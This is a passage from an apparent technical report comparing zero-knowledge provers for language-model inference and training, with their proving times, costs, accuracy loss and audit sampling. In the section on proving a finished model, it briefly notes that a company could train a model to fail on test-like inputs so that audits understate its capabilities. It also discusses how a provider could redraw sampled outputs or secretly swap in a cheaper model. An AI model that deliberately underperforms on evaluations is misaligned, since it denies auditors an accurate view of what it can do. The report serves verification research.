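A more detailed profile is available for a slightly earlier version, which took 900 milliseconds for the proving pass of one layer at 4,096 tokens. Preparing data between sumchecks took 268 milliseconds, and the sumchecks took 512. Of those 512 milliseconds, 133 went to lookups and constraints in the layer's feed-forward part, 119 to softmax, and 100 to combining claims about committed data before opening it. The other sumchecks, including those for the matrix products, took the remaining 160 milliseconds or so. At 16,384 tokens, softmax took 1.25 of 4.22 seconds, so its share of the total time rose from 13% to 30%.

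### Six provers compared

The proportions differ in other systems. In their November 2026 study, Xia and colleagues timed six publicly available provers on Nvidia A100 chips and ordinary processors. They sorted each prover's time into eight categories, such as generating the trace, sumcheck, lookups and opening commitments. For most configurations they took the median of three runs after one warm-up, but some of the longest had only one timed run. The study compares shares of time rather than speeds because the provers use different fields and security levels.

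| Prover | Workload | Largest shares of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Inference, 7 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | Opening 36%, trace generation 32% |
| zkLLM | The same model, 2,048 tokens | Trace generation 44%, opening 26% |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | Opening 47% |
| VeriLoRA | The same model, 2,048 tokens | Lookups at least 27%, opening 26% |
| DeepProve | Inference on a GPU, 0.27 billion parameters | Sumcheck and lookups combined 45–63% |
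| Expander | One transformer block | Sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | One feed-forward block | Commitment 56% |

The sixth prover, VeriDP, handles private training of very small networks and spends almost no time on commitments. None of the large-model provers in the study uses hash-based commitments, a design that Solberg's profile does cover.

VeriLoRA took about 11.5 seconds to open the fixed weights of the 7-billion-parameter model and 12.4 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model. The time for the smaller model's weights varied by less than 1% between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the time to open its intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Opening the weights took 30% of the proving time for the shortest text but less than 5% for the longest, so sharing one opening of the weights among several requests would help most when the texts are short.

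Moving data took at most 8% of the proving time in Xia and colleagues' measurements, but provers often ran out of memory and couldn't produce a proof. DeepProve failed on a 40-gigabyte chip while committing to a model with only 0.27 billion parameters, because the model's vocabulary table was too large. It worked on an 80-gigabyte chip, but needed 260 gigabytes of the host computer's memory for 1,024 tokens, up from 60 gigabytes for 64 tokens. The fine-tuning step described earlier, which failed on the smaller chip, used up to 56 gigabytes.

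### What faster hardware could cut

Speeding up one part of a proof helps only in proportion to that part's share of the proving time. If trace generation took no time, zkLLM's 2,048-token proof would be only 1.8 times faster. Eliminating sumcheck would make Expander five to seven times faster. Chimera, one of the accelerators that Xia and colleagues review, made sumcheck eight times faster on a GPU but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the commitment became the bottleneck.

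Which hardware would help also depends on the operation. Xia and colleagues tested seven in isolation: sumcheck, lookups, hashing, encoding, field multiplication, a Fourier transform for finite fields, and the elliptic-curve sums. Encoding used about 75% of the chip's memory bandwidth, so faster memory would speed it up. Sumcheck used at most 59% and was limited by how many integer instructions the chip could issue. Lookups used 5% or less because parallel threads spent much of their time waiting for one another while computing the fractions. Sable's version of lookups avoids most of the division by keeping numerators and denominators separate, and its large rounds reach 83–88% of the memory bandwidth. A change in software can therefore change which chip would be best.

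Some projects use the idle matrix units for proving. TensorZKP builds field arithmetic out of low-precision matrix products and is 36 times as fast as an ordinary GPU prover. Specialized chips could be faster still. UniZK, a design for hash-based proofs, averages 46 times the speed of a GPU. A speedup that large would bring Sable's proving time close to the inference time, but there is little evidence that it would carry over to language models. Only three of the 20 accelerators in the review come with tests on neural networks, all of them convolutional networks of the kind used for images. None is built around lookups, and only one speeds up trace generation. Proof methods also change so quickly that a dedicated chip could be obsolete before it ships.

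Faster arithmetic does not solve the memory problem, and it does little for the many short steps that must run one after another. Sable's 4,096-token proof draws about half a million random challenges, each of which depends on the prover's previous messages. In the detailed profile, 4,600 short sumcheck rounds took 80 of the 900 milliseconds per layer. If those rounds took just as long and everything else took no time, the proving pass would be only 11 times faster.

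Software optimizations have had mixed results. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM. Two saved time and two added time, and the total went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Solberg recorded the GPU instructions for one layer and replayed them for the others, which reduced the time for the 4,096-token proof from 133 to 106 seconds.

### The accuracy lost to whole numbers

Proving a model exactly also changes the model, because the proof covers an integer version rather than the 16-bit original. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, which means it predicts the text less well. The most likely token differs between the two versions at 13.7% of positions.

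The effect on task scores is smaller. Solberg also converted two Qwen3 models, and both scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Many of the changed tokens are presumably near-ties, where either token would be acceptable.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which also proves an integer version of a model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg cites disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% between FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick and the 16-bit model on two sets of WikiText-2 passages. These rates are lower than Sable's 13.7%, but Maverick is a different and much larger model, and FlashProve has no task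 benchmark results to compare.

Some of the loss is avoidable. Solberg traces about a third of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B to the rounding of queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares to weight earlier tokens. For the Qwen3 models, dividing the available precision more carefully between queries and keys removed 53% of the gap in one and 23% in the other, without making the proof larger or slower.

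Small differences still matter for verification, because one changed token can alter everything that follows. If the 16-bit and integer versions disagreed independently at 13.7% of positions, they would agree on ten tokens in a row less than a quarter of the time. Real replies may be more predictable than Wikipedia articles, but a provider could not answer with the 16-bit model and prove the reply with the integer one. An inspector would also need to run any risk evaluation on the integer version.

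## What does it cost to prove an inference, and how fast has that fallen?

A single GPU can now prove the inference of a commercial-size language model, though the proof takes minutes. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg's system Sable proves inference for models with around 30 billion parameters. In August 2026, the startup Attestable reported figures for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

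| Prover and model | Sequences × tokens | Chip | Proving time | GPU and host memory | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 221–226 s | 80 GB card, 290 GB | 18.8 MB per request | 17–21 s per request |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 37 and 101 GiB | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 64 and 155 GiB | 239 MiB | 27 s |
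| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 72 and 175 GiB | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 182 s | 49 and 101 GiB | 153 MiB | 23 s |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B (company's own alpha figures) | 4 × 4,096 | H100 | about 213 s | unpublished | 4–8 MiB | 0.2–0.6 s |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B (company's own alpha figures) | 1 × 16,384 | H100 | about 309 s | unpublished | 4–8 MiB | 0.2–0.6 s |

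Attestable's proving times follow from the speeds it reports, 77 and 53 tokens per second.

FlashProve reaches about 110 tokens per second only when it proves many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 17 tokens per second for a single request, 111 for a batch of 24 and 123 for a batch of 64, though the largest batch is unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card. A 1,024-token request therefore takes 59 seconds of GPU time alone and 9.3 seconds as one of 24, but everyone in that batch waits almost four minutes. Part of the gain presumably comes from sharing memory transfers, because the prover keeps Maverick's weights in host memory and moves them to the GPU one layer at a time. Sable gains less from batching, with a 4,096-token sequence taking 92.5 seconds alone and 63 seconds as one of four.

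Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead multiple as about 72 across runs and 94 at the heaviest load. The baseline is vLLM, a standard serving engine, running Maverick in 8-bit arithmetic on eight H100s. The multiples imply that vLLM processed between 8,000 and 10,500 tokens per second per chip. An H100 working at the speed of Meta's Llama run would process about 12,400, so the baseline chips were busy, and idle hardware did not make the multiples look smaller.

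Attestable's figures are harder to judge because, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis by August 12, and outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks. If the figures hold, its proofs are at least 30 times smaller than Sable's for the same sequences, and a processor checks them at least 40 times faster. This is possible in principle because a prover can shrink a large proof by producing a second, smaller proof that a verifier would have accepted the first one (recursion). Solberg estimates that the hashing part of this step would add about 5.5 seconds to a 92.5-second proof, but has not built the full step. Before anyone plans around Attestable's numbers, they need support similar to that provided by two other projects. The Sable release includes the command behind each published table, and *FlashProve-Next*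 (2026) labels each claim as proved, measured, estimated or assumed.

Other provers have results only for much smaller models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and 86 for Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to up to 1,855 tokens per minute and reduces the memory each machine needs. FlashProve processes about 6,700 tokens per minute for a model with 130 times as many active parameters as GPT-2.

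Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so that many machines can prove different layers at once. The proof for each layer is about 7 kilobytes. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where proving one layer takes 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPT-2's width is 768. Wang projects 68 seconds per layer at that width on a GPU, or 14 minutes for GPT-2's 12 layers in sequence. This projection is based on processor timings and an assumed GPU speedup, so it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

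### What the proofs cover

FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second counts every token that passes through the model, but by default the proof checks very few of them as output. By Solberg's account, each default proof takes a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token, which must be the model's first choice. A batch of 24 requests therefore certifies 24 output tokens in 223 seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test than requiring each to be the model's first choice. Solberg is describing a competing system, but the description matches the published timings, since 24 windows of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds is 110 tokens per second.

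Most chat services draw each token at random, with likelier tokens given a better chance, and the provider controls the draw. If a proof does not cover this step, the provider can redraw until it gets a reply it prefers, and every version will look like genuine output. FlashProve does not check the draw. Sable prevents redrawing by deriving the random numbers from a seed that depends on a number from the client. For a 4,096-token sequence, this adds 304 lookups to the roughly 108 billion already required, and no measurable time. Sable also proves that the reply stopped where it should have, whereas FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as complete.

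DeepProve also covers all the generated tokens, which Gailly and colleagues regard as the main difference from earlier work. Their prover certifies the finished sequence rather than repeating generation step by step inside the proof. This avoids a circuit whose size grows with the square of the sequence length.

Unlike FlashProve, DeepProve and NanoZK, Sable does not hide the model's weights, so it is suited to models with public weights, for which anyone can recompute the commitment. Secret weights would also create a soundness problem, because Sable's protection against wraparound assumes that all the committed weights are small integers. Nobody outside the company could confirm this for a closed model. The company would need to prove once per model that the weights are small integers, which would take about 33 billion lookups, less than 5% of the number in a single 16,384-token proof.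 Solberg has not built this proof either.

FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens excludes many ordinary requests, such as questions about a long document. Attestable's limit is 16,384 tokens, a sixteenth of the 256,000 or so that Gemma 4 31B can handle. Each token costs more to prove in a longer text, because attention's share of the work grows with length. Sable takes 1.57 times as long to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens as four of 4,096. Attention accounts for about half the work at 16,384 tokens, so at 16 times that length, each token would cost roughly 8.5 times as much to prove, if the prover had enough memory.

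The proofs also differ in how much assurance they offer about the software. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, accepts honest proofs and hides the weights. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code. No formal proof covers the prover program, where an error could leak the weights but should not make a correct verifier accept a false claim.

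### From 30 picoseconds to about half a picosecond

The table gives proving time in picoseconds per parameter per token, to compare systems that ran different models. For mixture-of-experts models, it counts only the parameters that each token uses. The starting point is zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), whose largest test took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of Llama 2 13B on an A100.

| System | Calculation | Picoseconds per parameter per token |
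|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 803 s ÷ (13.0 billion × 2,048) | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 223 s ÷ (16.15 billion × 24,576) | 0.56 |
| Sable, 1 × 4,096 | 92.5 s ÷ (32.5 billion × 4,096) | 0.69 |
| Sable, 4 × 4,096 | 253.1 s ÷ (32.5 billion × 16,384) | 0.48 |
| Sable, 1 × 16,384 | 397.5 s ÷ (32.5 billion × 16,384) | 0.75 |
| Sable, mixture of experts, 4 × 4,096 | 181.9 s ÷ (3.3 billion × 16,384) | 3.4 |
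| Attestable's own figure, 4 × 4,096 | 1 s ÷ (31 billion × 77) | 0.42 |

The cost of proving an inference fell by a factor of 40 to 64 from zkLLM to Sable's dense-model proofs. For a single 4,096-token sequence the factor was 44, or about 4.5- to 6.6-fold per year if the two systems are two to two and a half years apart. This rate compares only two systems, with different designs, so it doesn't establish a steady trend.

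FlashProve's 0.56 picoseconds is about 110 times the 0.005 picoseconds of a plain forward pass on a busy H100, which is reasonably close to the measured multiples of 72 and 94.

For a mixture-of-experts model, this measure depends on which parameters are counted. When only active parameters count, the figure for Sable's mixture-of-experts model is 3.4 picoseconds, seven times that of its dense model. When all 30.5 billion parameters count, it falls to 0.36 picoseconds, below the dense model's figure. Neither choice is quite right, because only part of the proving work depends on the unused experts.

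Small models look much worse on this measure. DeepProve's speed on GPT-2 works out at about 2,800 picoseconds per parameter per token, partly because many parts of the work, such as lookup tables and attention, do not shrink in proportion to the parameter count. Hardware also affects the figure. noze cites a time of 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B from zkPyTorch, a system by Xie, Lu and colleagues. That is almost 19,000 picoseconds per parameter, but on one processor core. The measure is most useful for comparing GPU provers running large models.

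### How much of the fall came from better algorithms?

Sable ran on an RTX PRO 6000, a newer chip than the A100 used for zkLLM. Solberg notes that the newer chip has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores and runs them at a higher clock speed. If it were six times as fast for this work, software and proof design would account for the remaining factor of roughly 7 to 11. Six is probably too high, because the two chips read memory at similar speeds and memory speed limits some proving steps. Software and proof design could therefore account for more.

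Comparing results on ordinary processors reduces the influence of hardware. Wang lists a proving time of 67 minutes for GPT-2 with ZKML, a 2024 system that compiles models into general-purpose circuits. The prover in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for language models, took 21.8 seconds for the same model. Both ran on 32 processor threads, so if the two proofs cover the same work, the 184-fold difference must come mostly from the design. It is uncertain whether they do, because Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and Solberg leaves it out of the normalized comparison because Qu and colleagues do not state the number of tokens.

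Gailly and colleagues make a similar criticism of zkLLM, which they say concentrates on particular components such as softmax. If they are right, a complete proof in 2024 would have taken more than 30 picoseconds, and proving time fell further than the table suggests.

Some of the saving came from accepting larger proofs that leak information about the weights. zkLLM hides the weights and produces a very short proof, 126 kilobytes for GPT-2. To do this, it uses elliptic curves and a field whose elements are about 255 bits long. Sable uses a 31-bit field, which is much faster on a GPU, but its proofs run to hundreds of megabytes and leak the weights over time.

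Dropping zero knowledge cannot explain most of the fall in cost, though, because FlashProve hides the weights and is still 54 times as cheap as zkLLM per active parameter and token. FlashProve ran on an H100 and used shorter texts, which require less attention work per token. Its proofs are large, at 18.8 megabytes. The newer proofs are stronger in other respects. Both FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, which known quantum algorithms would weaken much less than elliptic curves. Sable also fixes every rounding decision, whereas zkLLM approximates the non-linear functions.

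On the evidence so far, faster chips explain a modest part of the fall in proving costs, and most of the rest comes from smaller finite fields, hash-based commitments and provers written for GPUs. The main drawback is that the proofs are larger. Recursion may remove that drawback for a few percent more proving time, but its full overhead is unknown.

On the same chip, a perfect implementation of Sable's current design might be 1.6 to 2.5 times faster. Before building Sable, Solberg estimated proving times from operation counts and hardware speeds. The central estimate was 38 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 254 seconds for 16,384, while Sable actually takes 92.5 and 398 seconds. The estimate could be off by a factor of two. Another 40-fold fall would need a different proof design, specialized chips or models that are easier to prove. For example, some models restrict attention in most layers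 to a window of recent tokens, which would remove most of the attention work in a long proof.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, is more optimistic and describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. It mentions a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how research groups have narrowed the gap between proving and inference over two years. With enough chips, a provider could already prove tokens as fast as it serves them. Delivering a proof as soon as a reply ends is harder, because FlashProve takes about a minute to prove a single short request, and adding chips shortens that time only if they can share the work on one proof.

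### Proving a whole service, or one reply in a thousand

Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day with a model like Qwen2.5-32B, and each request and its reply total 4,096 tokens. Proving the requests in groups of four takes 63 seconds per request on an RTX PRO 6000. Solberg uses a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for this chip.

| | Every reply | One reply in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
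| Chips proving around the clock | 732,000 | 732 |
| Rental cost per day | $44 million | $44,000 |
| Proof data per day | 63 petabytes | 63 terabytes |
| Processor cores checking around the clock | 78,000 | 78 |

Under Solberg's cost model, this chip proves about as fast as an H100. Proving every reply from a model far smaller than frontier models would therefore occupy about half of the largest data center Epoch AI knows of. Proving one reply in a thousand would cost about $16 million a year, which a company with that many users could afford.

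For a baseline that resembles a busy service, we can use Solberg's timing of a batch of 32 requests, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. SGLang, using 8-bit arithmetic, took 45 seconds for the whole batch. Proving it at the per-token speed of a grouped Sable proof would take about 2,280 seconds, or 51 times as long. If the job consisted only of reading prompts, the multiple would be about 140, because a chip reads tokens faster than it generates them, while proving takes about the same time per token for either. The multiple is therefore lower when replies are long.

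If proving a reply takes 51 times the chip time of generating it, proving one reply in a thousand adds about 5% to the service's chip time. FlashProve's multiples of 72 to 94 would add 7–9%. Proving one reply in ten thousand would add less than 1% with either system.

But if the inspector chooses which replies to check after the provider has sent them, the provider has to serve every reply with the integer model. Solberg's integer engine took 77 seconds to finish the batch of 32 requests, 72% longer than SGLang took in 8-bit arithmetic. For a provider that now serves in 8-bit arithmetic, the extra time costs more than ten times as much as the sampled proofs. The slowdown may be temporary, because Solberg's engine reads only two prompts at a time and runs part of its arithmetic on code for an older generation of chips. It already finishes the batch slightly sooner than SGLang running the 16-bit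 model, whose larger weights leave too little memory to handle all 32 requests at once.

Sampling detects routine substitution well but is likely to miss a single false reply. Proving one in every thousand replies would take a million proofs a day for this service. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for one reply in 100,000, the sample would include about ten of those replies each day. A single tampered reply would go unchecked 999 times out of 1,000. Sampling at this rate may be enough for a customer who wants to know which model they are paying for, but not for someone worried about one targeted manipulation.

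The one-time setup work remains small even at this scale. FlashProve spends about 39 minutes committing to Maverick's weights, and each commitment can keep them hidden for only about 16 million requests. A service that proved a billion requests a day would use up a commitment every 23 minutes, so it would need about two machines to keep making new ones. Clients would download 6.5 megabytes for each new commitment. If the service proved only one request in a thousand, a commitment would last 16 days.

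### Why the price can fall while the multiple stays the same

The price of a proof is the proving time multiplied by the hourly price of the chip. At $2.50 per hour, a 4,096-token Sable proof costs 6.4 cents, about 50 times the roughly 0.13 cents that the inference itself costs on Solberg's engine. Halving the rental price would halve both costs and leave that ratio unchanged, as would a new chip that ran both jobs twice as fast for the same hourly price.

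The multiple rises when serving gets cheaper but proving does not. NVIDIA reports that software changes alone cut the cost of serving gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens in two months. Such a change would raise a prover's multiple from 72 to almost 400, even though each proof would cost the same. Such improvements are common because engineers put far more effort into serving than into proving. New chips also tend to add faster low-precision matrix units, which current provers hardly use.

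Serving costs also vary widely at any one time. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists July 2026 costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. For the same workload and target speed, a million tokens cost from $1.41 on Nvidia's B300 to $5.92 on its GB200 NVL72 system. If a proof had a fixed price, the ratio of that price to the serving cost would be about four times as high on the B300.

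For a customer or an auditor, the price matters more than the multiple. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a grouped Sable proof costs about $10.70 per million tokens, and FlashProve would cost about $6.20 if an H100 rented for the same amount. A bank might pay that to document a loan decision, however little the inference cost. But a provider that has to prove a fixed share of its traffic must set aside chips that could otherwise serve customers, and cheaper chips do not reduce the fraction of its fleet that this takes.

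## How much more does it cost to prove training?

Proving a frontier model's whole training run would take about a hundred times as much computing as the run itself, according to an optimistic extrapolation from inference proofs. Nobody has tried anything close to it. Researchers have proved complete training steps for networks with around 10 million parameters, 40,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. For models with billions of parameters, they have only proved steps that adjust a small add-on while the model itself stays fixed.

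### What a training step adds

If a layer computes Y = XW from its input X and weights W, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the two products of the backward pass are:

gradient for the weights = XᵀG

gradient for the layer below = GWᵀ

The symbol ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. This swap needs no proof, because the extension of the swapped matrix is the original extension with its row and column variables exchanged. Thaler's protocol can then prove both products. For the earlier example of the 4,096-token Qwen product, it adds about 0.02% to the multiplications in XᵀG and 0.04% to those in GWᵀ.

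The weight gradient of a batch is the sum of the gradients of its texts. The extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions, so the total's claimed value at a random point is the sum of one number from each text. The prover only has to commit to the total gradient.

As with inference, rounding and non-linear functions take much more work to prove than the matrix products. The prover has to commit to the rounded gradients and prove each rounding and derivative. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025), which describes the prover VeriLoRA under another name, uses three lookups for the activation function in Llama models. These tie the output to the rounded input, show that the rounding is correct and limit the remainder. The derivative needs another three lookups of the same kind. For softmax, the backward pass needs no new exponentials, but it needs more multiplications and roundings for every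 pair of tokens.

Gradients are also harder to express in whole numbers, because they vary widely in size and many are tiny. Xia and colleagues say it is an open question whether number formats that suit proofs preserve accuracy in training.

The optimizer then updates each weight w. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, AdamW computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m/(√v + ε) + λw)

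where g is the gradient, m and v are the running averages, and the Greek letters are fixed settings. For every weight, the proof has to cover a square root, a division and several roundings. Since w, m and v have all changed, the prover also has to commit to them again, whereas an inference service commits to its weights once.

The new commitments account for a smaller share of the proving time as the batch grows. At the speed FlashProve committed to Maverick, committing to the weights and both averages of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about two hours. At the proving speed assumed in the extrapolation below, the rest of the proof would take about 20 minutes for a step on a single 2,048-token text and 2,700 GPU-hours for a step on one of Llama's 16-million-token batches. The new commitments would add less than 0.1% to the time for the larger batch.

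### Linking a million steps

The proof of each step refers to two commitments, one to the weights and optimizer averages before the step and one to those after it. The verifier can link the steps by checking that each one starts from the commitment the previous one ended with. Different machines can then prove different steps at the same time, but the verifier's work grows with the length of the run. Liao and colleagues report that checking one fine-tuning step takes 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. At that rate, checking 1.1 million steps one after another would take 24 to 47 days, and each of Llama's steps was far larger than the ones they proved.

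One way to reduce this work is to prove many steps together. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, did this for networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The backward pass lets a gradient through only where the input was positive, so both passes depend on the input's sign. The prover commits to the absolute value Z′ of each input Z and to a sign S, which is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Three equations then describe both passes:

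Z = Z′(2S − 1), A = Z′S, G_Z = G_A S

Here A is the output, G_A is the gradient from the layer above, and G_Z is the gradient passed down. For an input of −3, Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so the output and the gradient passed down are both zero. The verifier draws a random number to combine the three equations into one.

These commitments fix the values on both sides of every activation function, so the prover doesn't have to work through the layers in order. It can stack matrices of the same shape from different layers and training steps, and add variables that index them. One sumcheck then covers all N matrix products in the stack, which adds about log N rounds to the proof instead of N separate proofs. But the prover still has to commit to every value, and it needs the data for all the stacked steps at once.

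zkDL took less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 small images. It ran on a GPU. Liang, Guo and colleagues describe earlier practical proofs of training as largely restricted to demonstration models such as logistic regression, in a paper on zkLLMPoT discussed below.

Recursion can keep the final proof small however long the run is. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen that works this way. The proof for step 100 shows that the step was computed correctly and that a valid proof exists for step 99. The proof for step 99 does the same for step 98, and so on back to the start. The verifier needs only the latest proof, which is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check.

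This convenience takes the prover a lot of computing time. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. That was still 43 times faster than generic recursion and used at least 224 times less memory. Liang and colleagues cite a later figure of about 15 minutes.

Kaizen took roughly a thousand times as long per step as zkDL for a network with the same number of parameters. Part of the difference is that Kaizen's network, VGG-11, applies each weight at many positions in an image. Kaizen's recursion and zkDL's use of a GPU presumably explain much of the rest.

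### Fine-tuning models with billions of parameters

VeriLoRA proves a limited kind of training called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights W fixed and trains only an adapter, which consists of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 (the width of B) has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

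Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on an 80-gigabyte A100. Each step trained on a single text, used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, and adjusted adapters for only one of the attention matrices in each layer. Proving a step took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the slowest. Generating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the prover allocated a total of 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory over the step, more than 200 times the size of the model's 16-bit weights. The work fit on one GPU only because the prover handled the layers one at a time.

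Xia and colleagues put VeriLoRA's overhead at about a thousand times the plain fine-tuning step, but their own tests of the 7-billion-parameter model give multiples of 5,000 at 64 tokens and 11,100 at 2,048. The larger multiples appear to use the wrong baseline. The 2,048-token proof took 253 seconds, so a multiple of 11,100 implies that the plain step took 23 milliseconds. A LoRA step requires about four operations per parameter per token, because it skips most of the weight gradients. That is 55 trillion operations for this model at 2,048 tokens. An A100, which peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, would need at least 180 milliseconds. The multiple therefore cannot be much above 1,400, and it is about 700 if the chip runs at half its peak speed. Twenty-three milliseconds would be plausible for just one of the model's 32 layers.

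VeriLoRA may also prove only part of a training step. The protocol lists proofs for matrix products, swapped matrices, element-by-element products, softmax and activation functions, but none for normalization or the loss. It is also surprisingly fast. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM, which uses similar cryptography, on a model and text of the same size, each layer took 47.8 seconds. At that rate, the forward pass alone would take 25 minutes for all 32 layers, six times as long as VeriLoRA's entire step. On the other hand, VeriLoRA uses lookups to prove swapped matrices, which need no proof of their own, so parts of it could be made faster.

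*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete design. It includes the AdamW optimizer, uses Merkle trees to commit to the training data and its licenses, and proves that each batch was drawn by the declared rule. It can also hide which examples were drawn. Recursion combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The integer version of the model has 2–3% higher perplexity than the original.

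Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for 2,048 tokens and adapters of rank 8 or 16. Xia and colleagues list the hardware as two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs and note that the model's size is not reported, so the result is of little use for estimating the time per step for larger models. On one GPU, a 31.2-second step would mean about 15 picoseconds per parameter per token for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2.2 for one with 7 billion.

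| System | Model | Training proved in one step | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | All weights, 64 images | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | All weights, 16 images | 15–22 min |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion parameters | Small adapters, one text | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues' system | Size not reported | Small adapters, 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 s |

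### Why adapters are cheaper

The prover saves the most by committing to the original weights once and reusing that commitment at every step. With full training, it would have to commit again to billions of weights and their running averages after each short text. The optimizer also updates far fewer weights. With rank-8 adapters on one matrix per layer, a 7-billion-parameter model has about 2 million trainable weights, or 0.03% of the total.

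Adapters also avoid the product XᵀG for most matrices, because fixed weights need no gradient. But they still require the forward pass and the gradients passed down through the layers. The prover therefore has to account for nearly all the same activations, softmax values and roundings as in full training, and these grow with the number of tokens. Frontier-sized batches spread the work of making new commitments over millions of tokens, so most of the adapters' advantage would disappear.

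### Proving what the finished model does

If the auditor only needs to know how well the finished model performs, the company doesn't have to prove the training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., October 2026) proposes a protocol for this. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss on some text, and an acceptable range for the result. The company then commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the company runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the claimed result.

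This is an inference proof with a score added at the end, so the compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Liang and colleagues report proving times for 512 tokens of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. These times cover only the model's main operations, each benchmarked separately, so they don't measure a complete proof. At 0.5 picoseconds per parameter per token, the speed of the fastest inference provers, auditing a 405-billion-parameter model on a million tokens would take about 56 GPU-hours.

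The auditor could also compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, score its answers to dangerous requests, or measure its loss on a particular document. An unusually low loss would suggest that the document was in the training data, but a normal loss would not show that it was absent.

But the proof does not show what data or how much compute the company used in the training run, which weights it started from, or whether it followed the declared procedure. A company that broke a limit on training compute could pass every test, because the resulting checkpoint would still behave as proven.

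Proof of a good score shows that the model can do a task, but proof of a poor score doesn't show that it can't, because the company may have trained it to fail on inputs that look like tests. Xia and colleagues warn that the model may also be effectively smaller than its declared architecture, because a company can choose weights that make much of the computation redundant.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving every step, by showing that the model is close to the optimum of its training objective. This works for simple models with a single best solution, but large neural networks have no known optimum to compare with.

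### Extrapolating to Llama 3.1 405B

Solberg's fastest inference proofs take 0.48 picoseconds per parameter per token on one GPU, so 0.5 picoseconds is a reasonable starting point. The forward passes of the whole run would take

0.5×10^-12 s × 405×10^9 parameters × 15.6×10^12 tokens = 3.2×10^12 s

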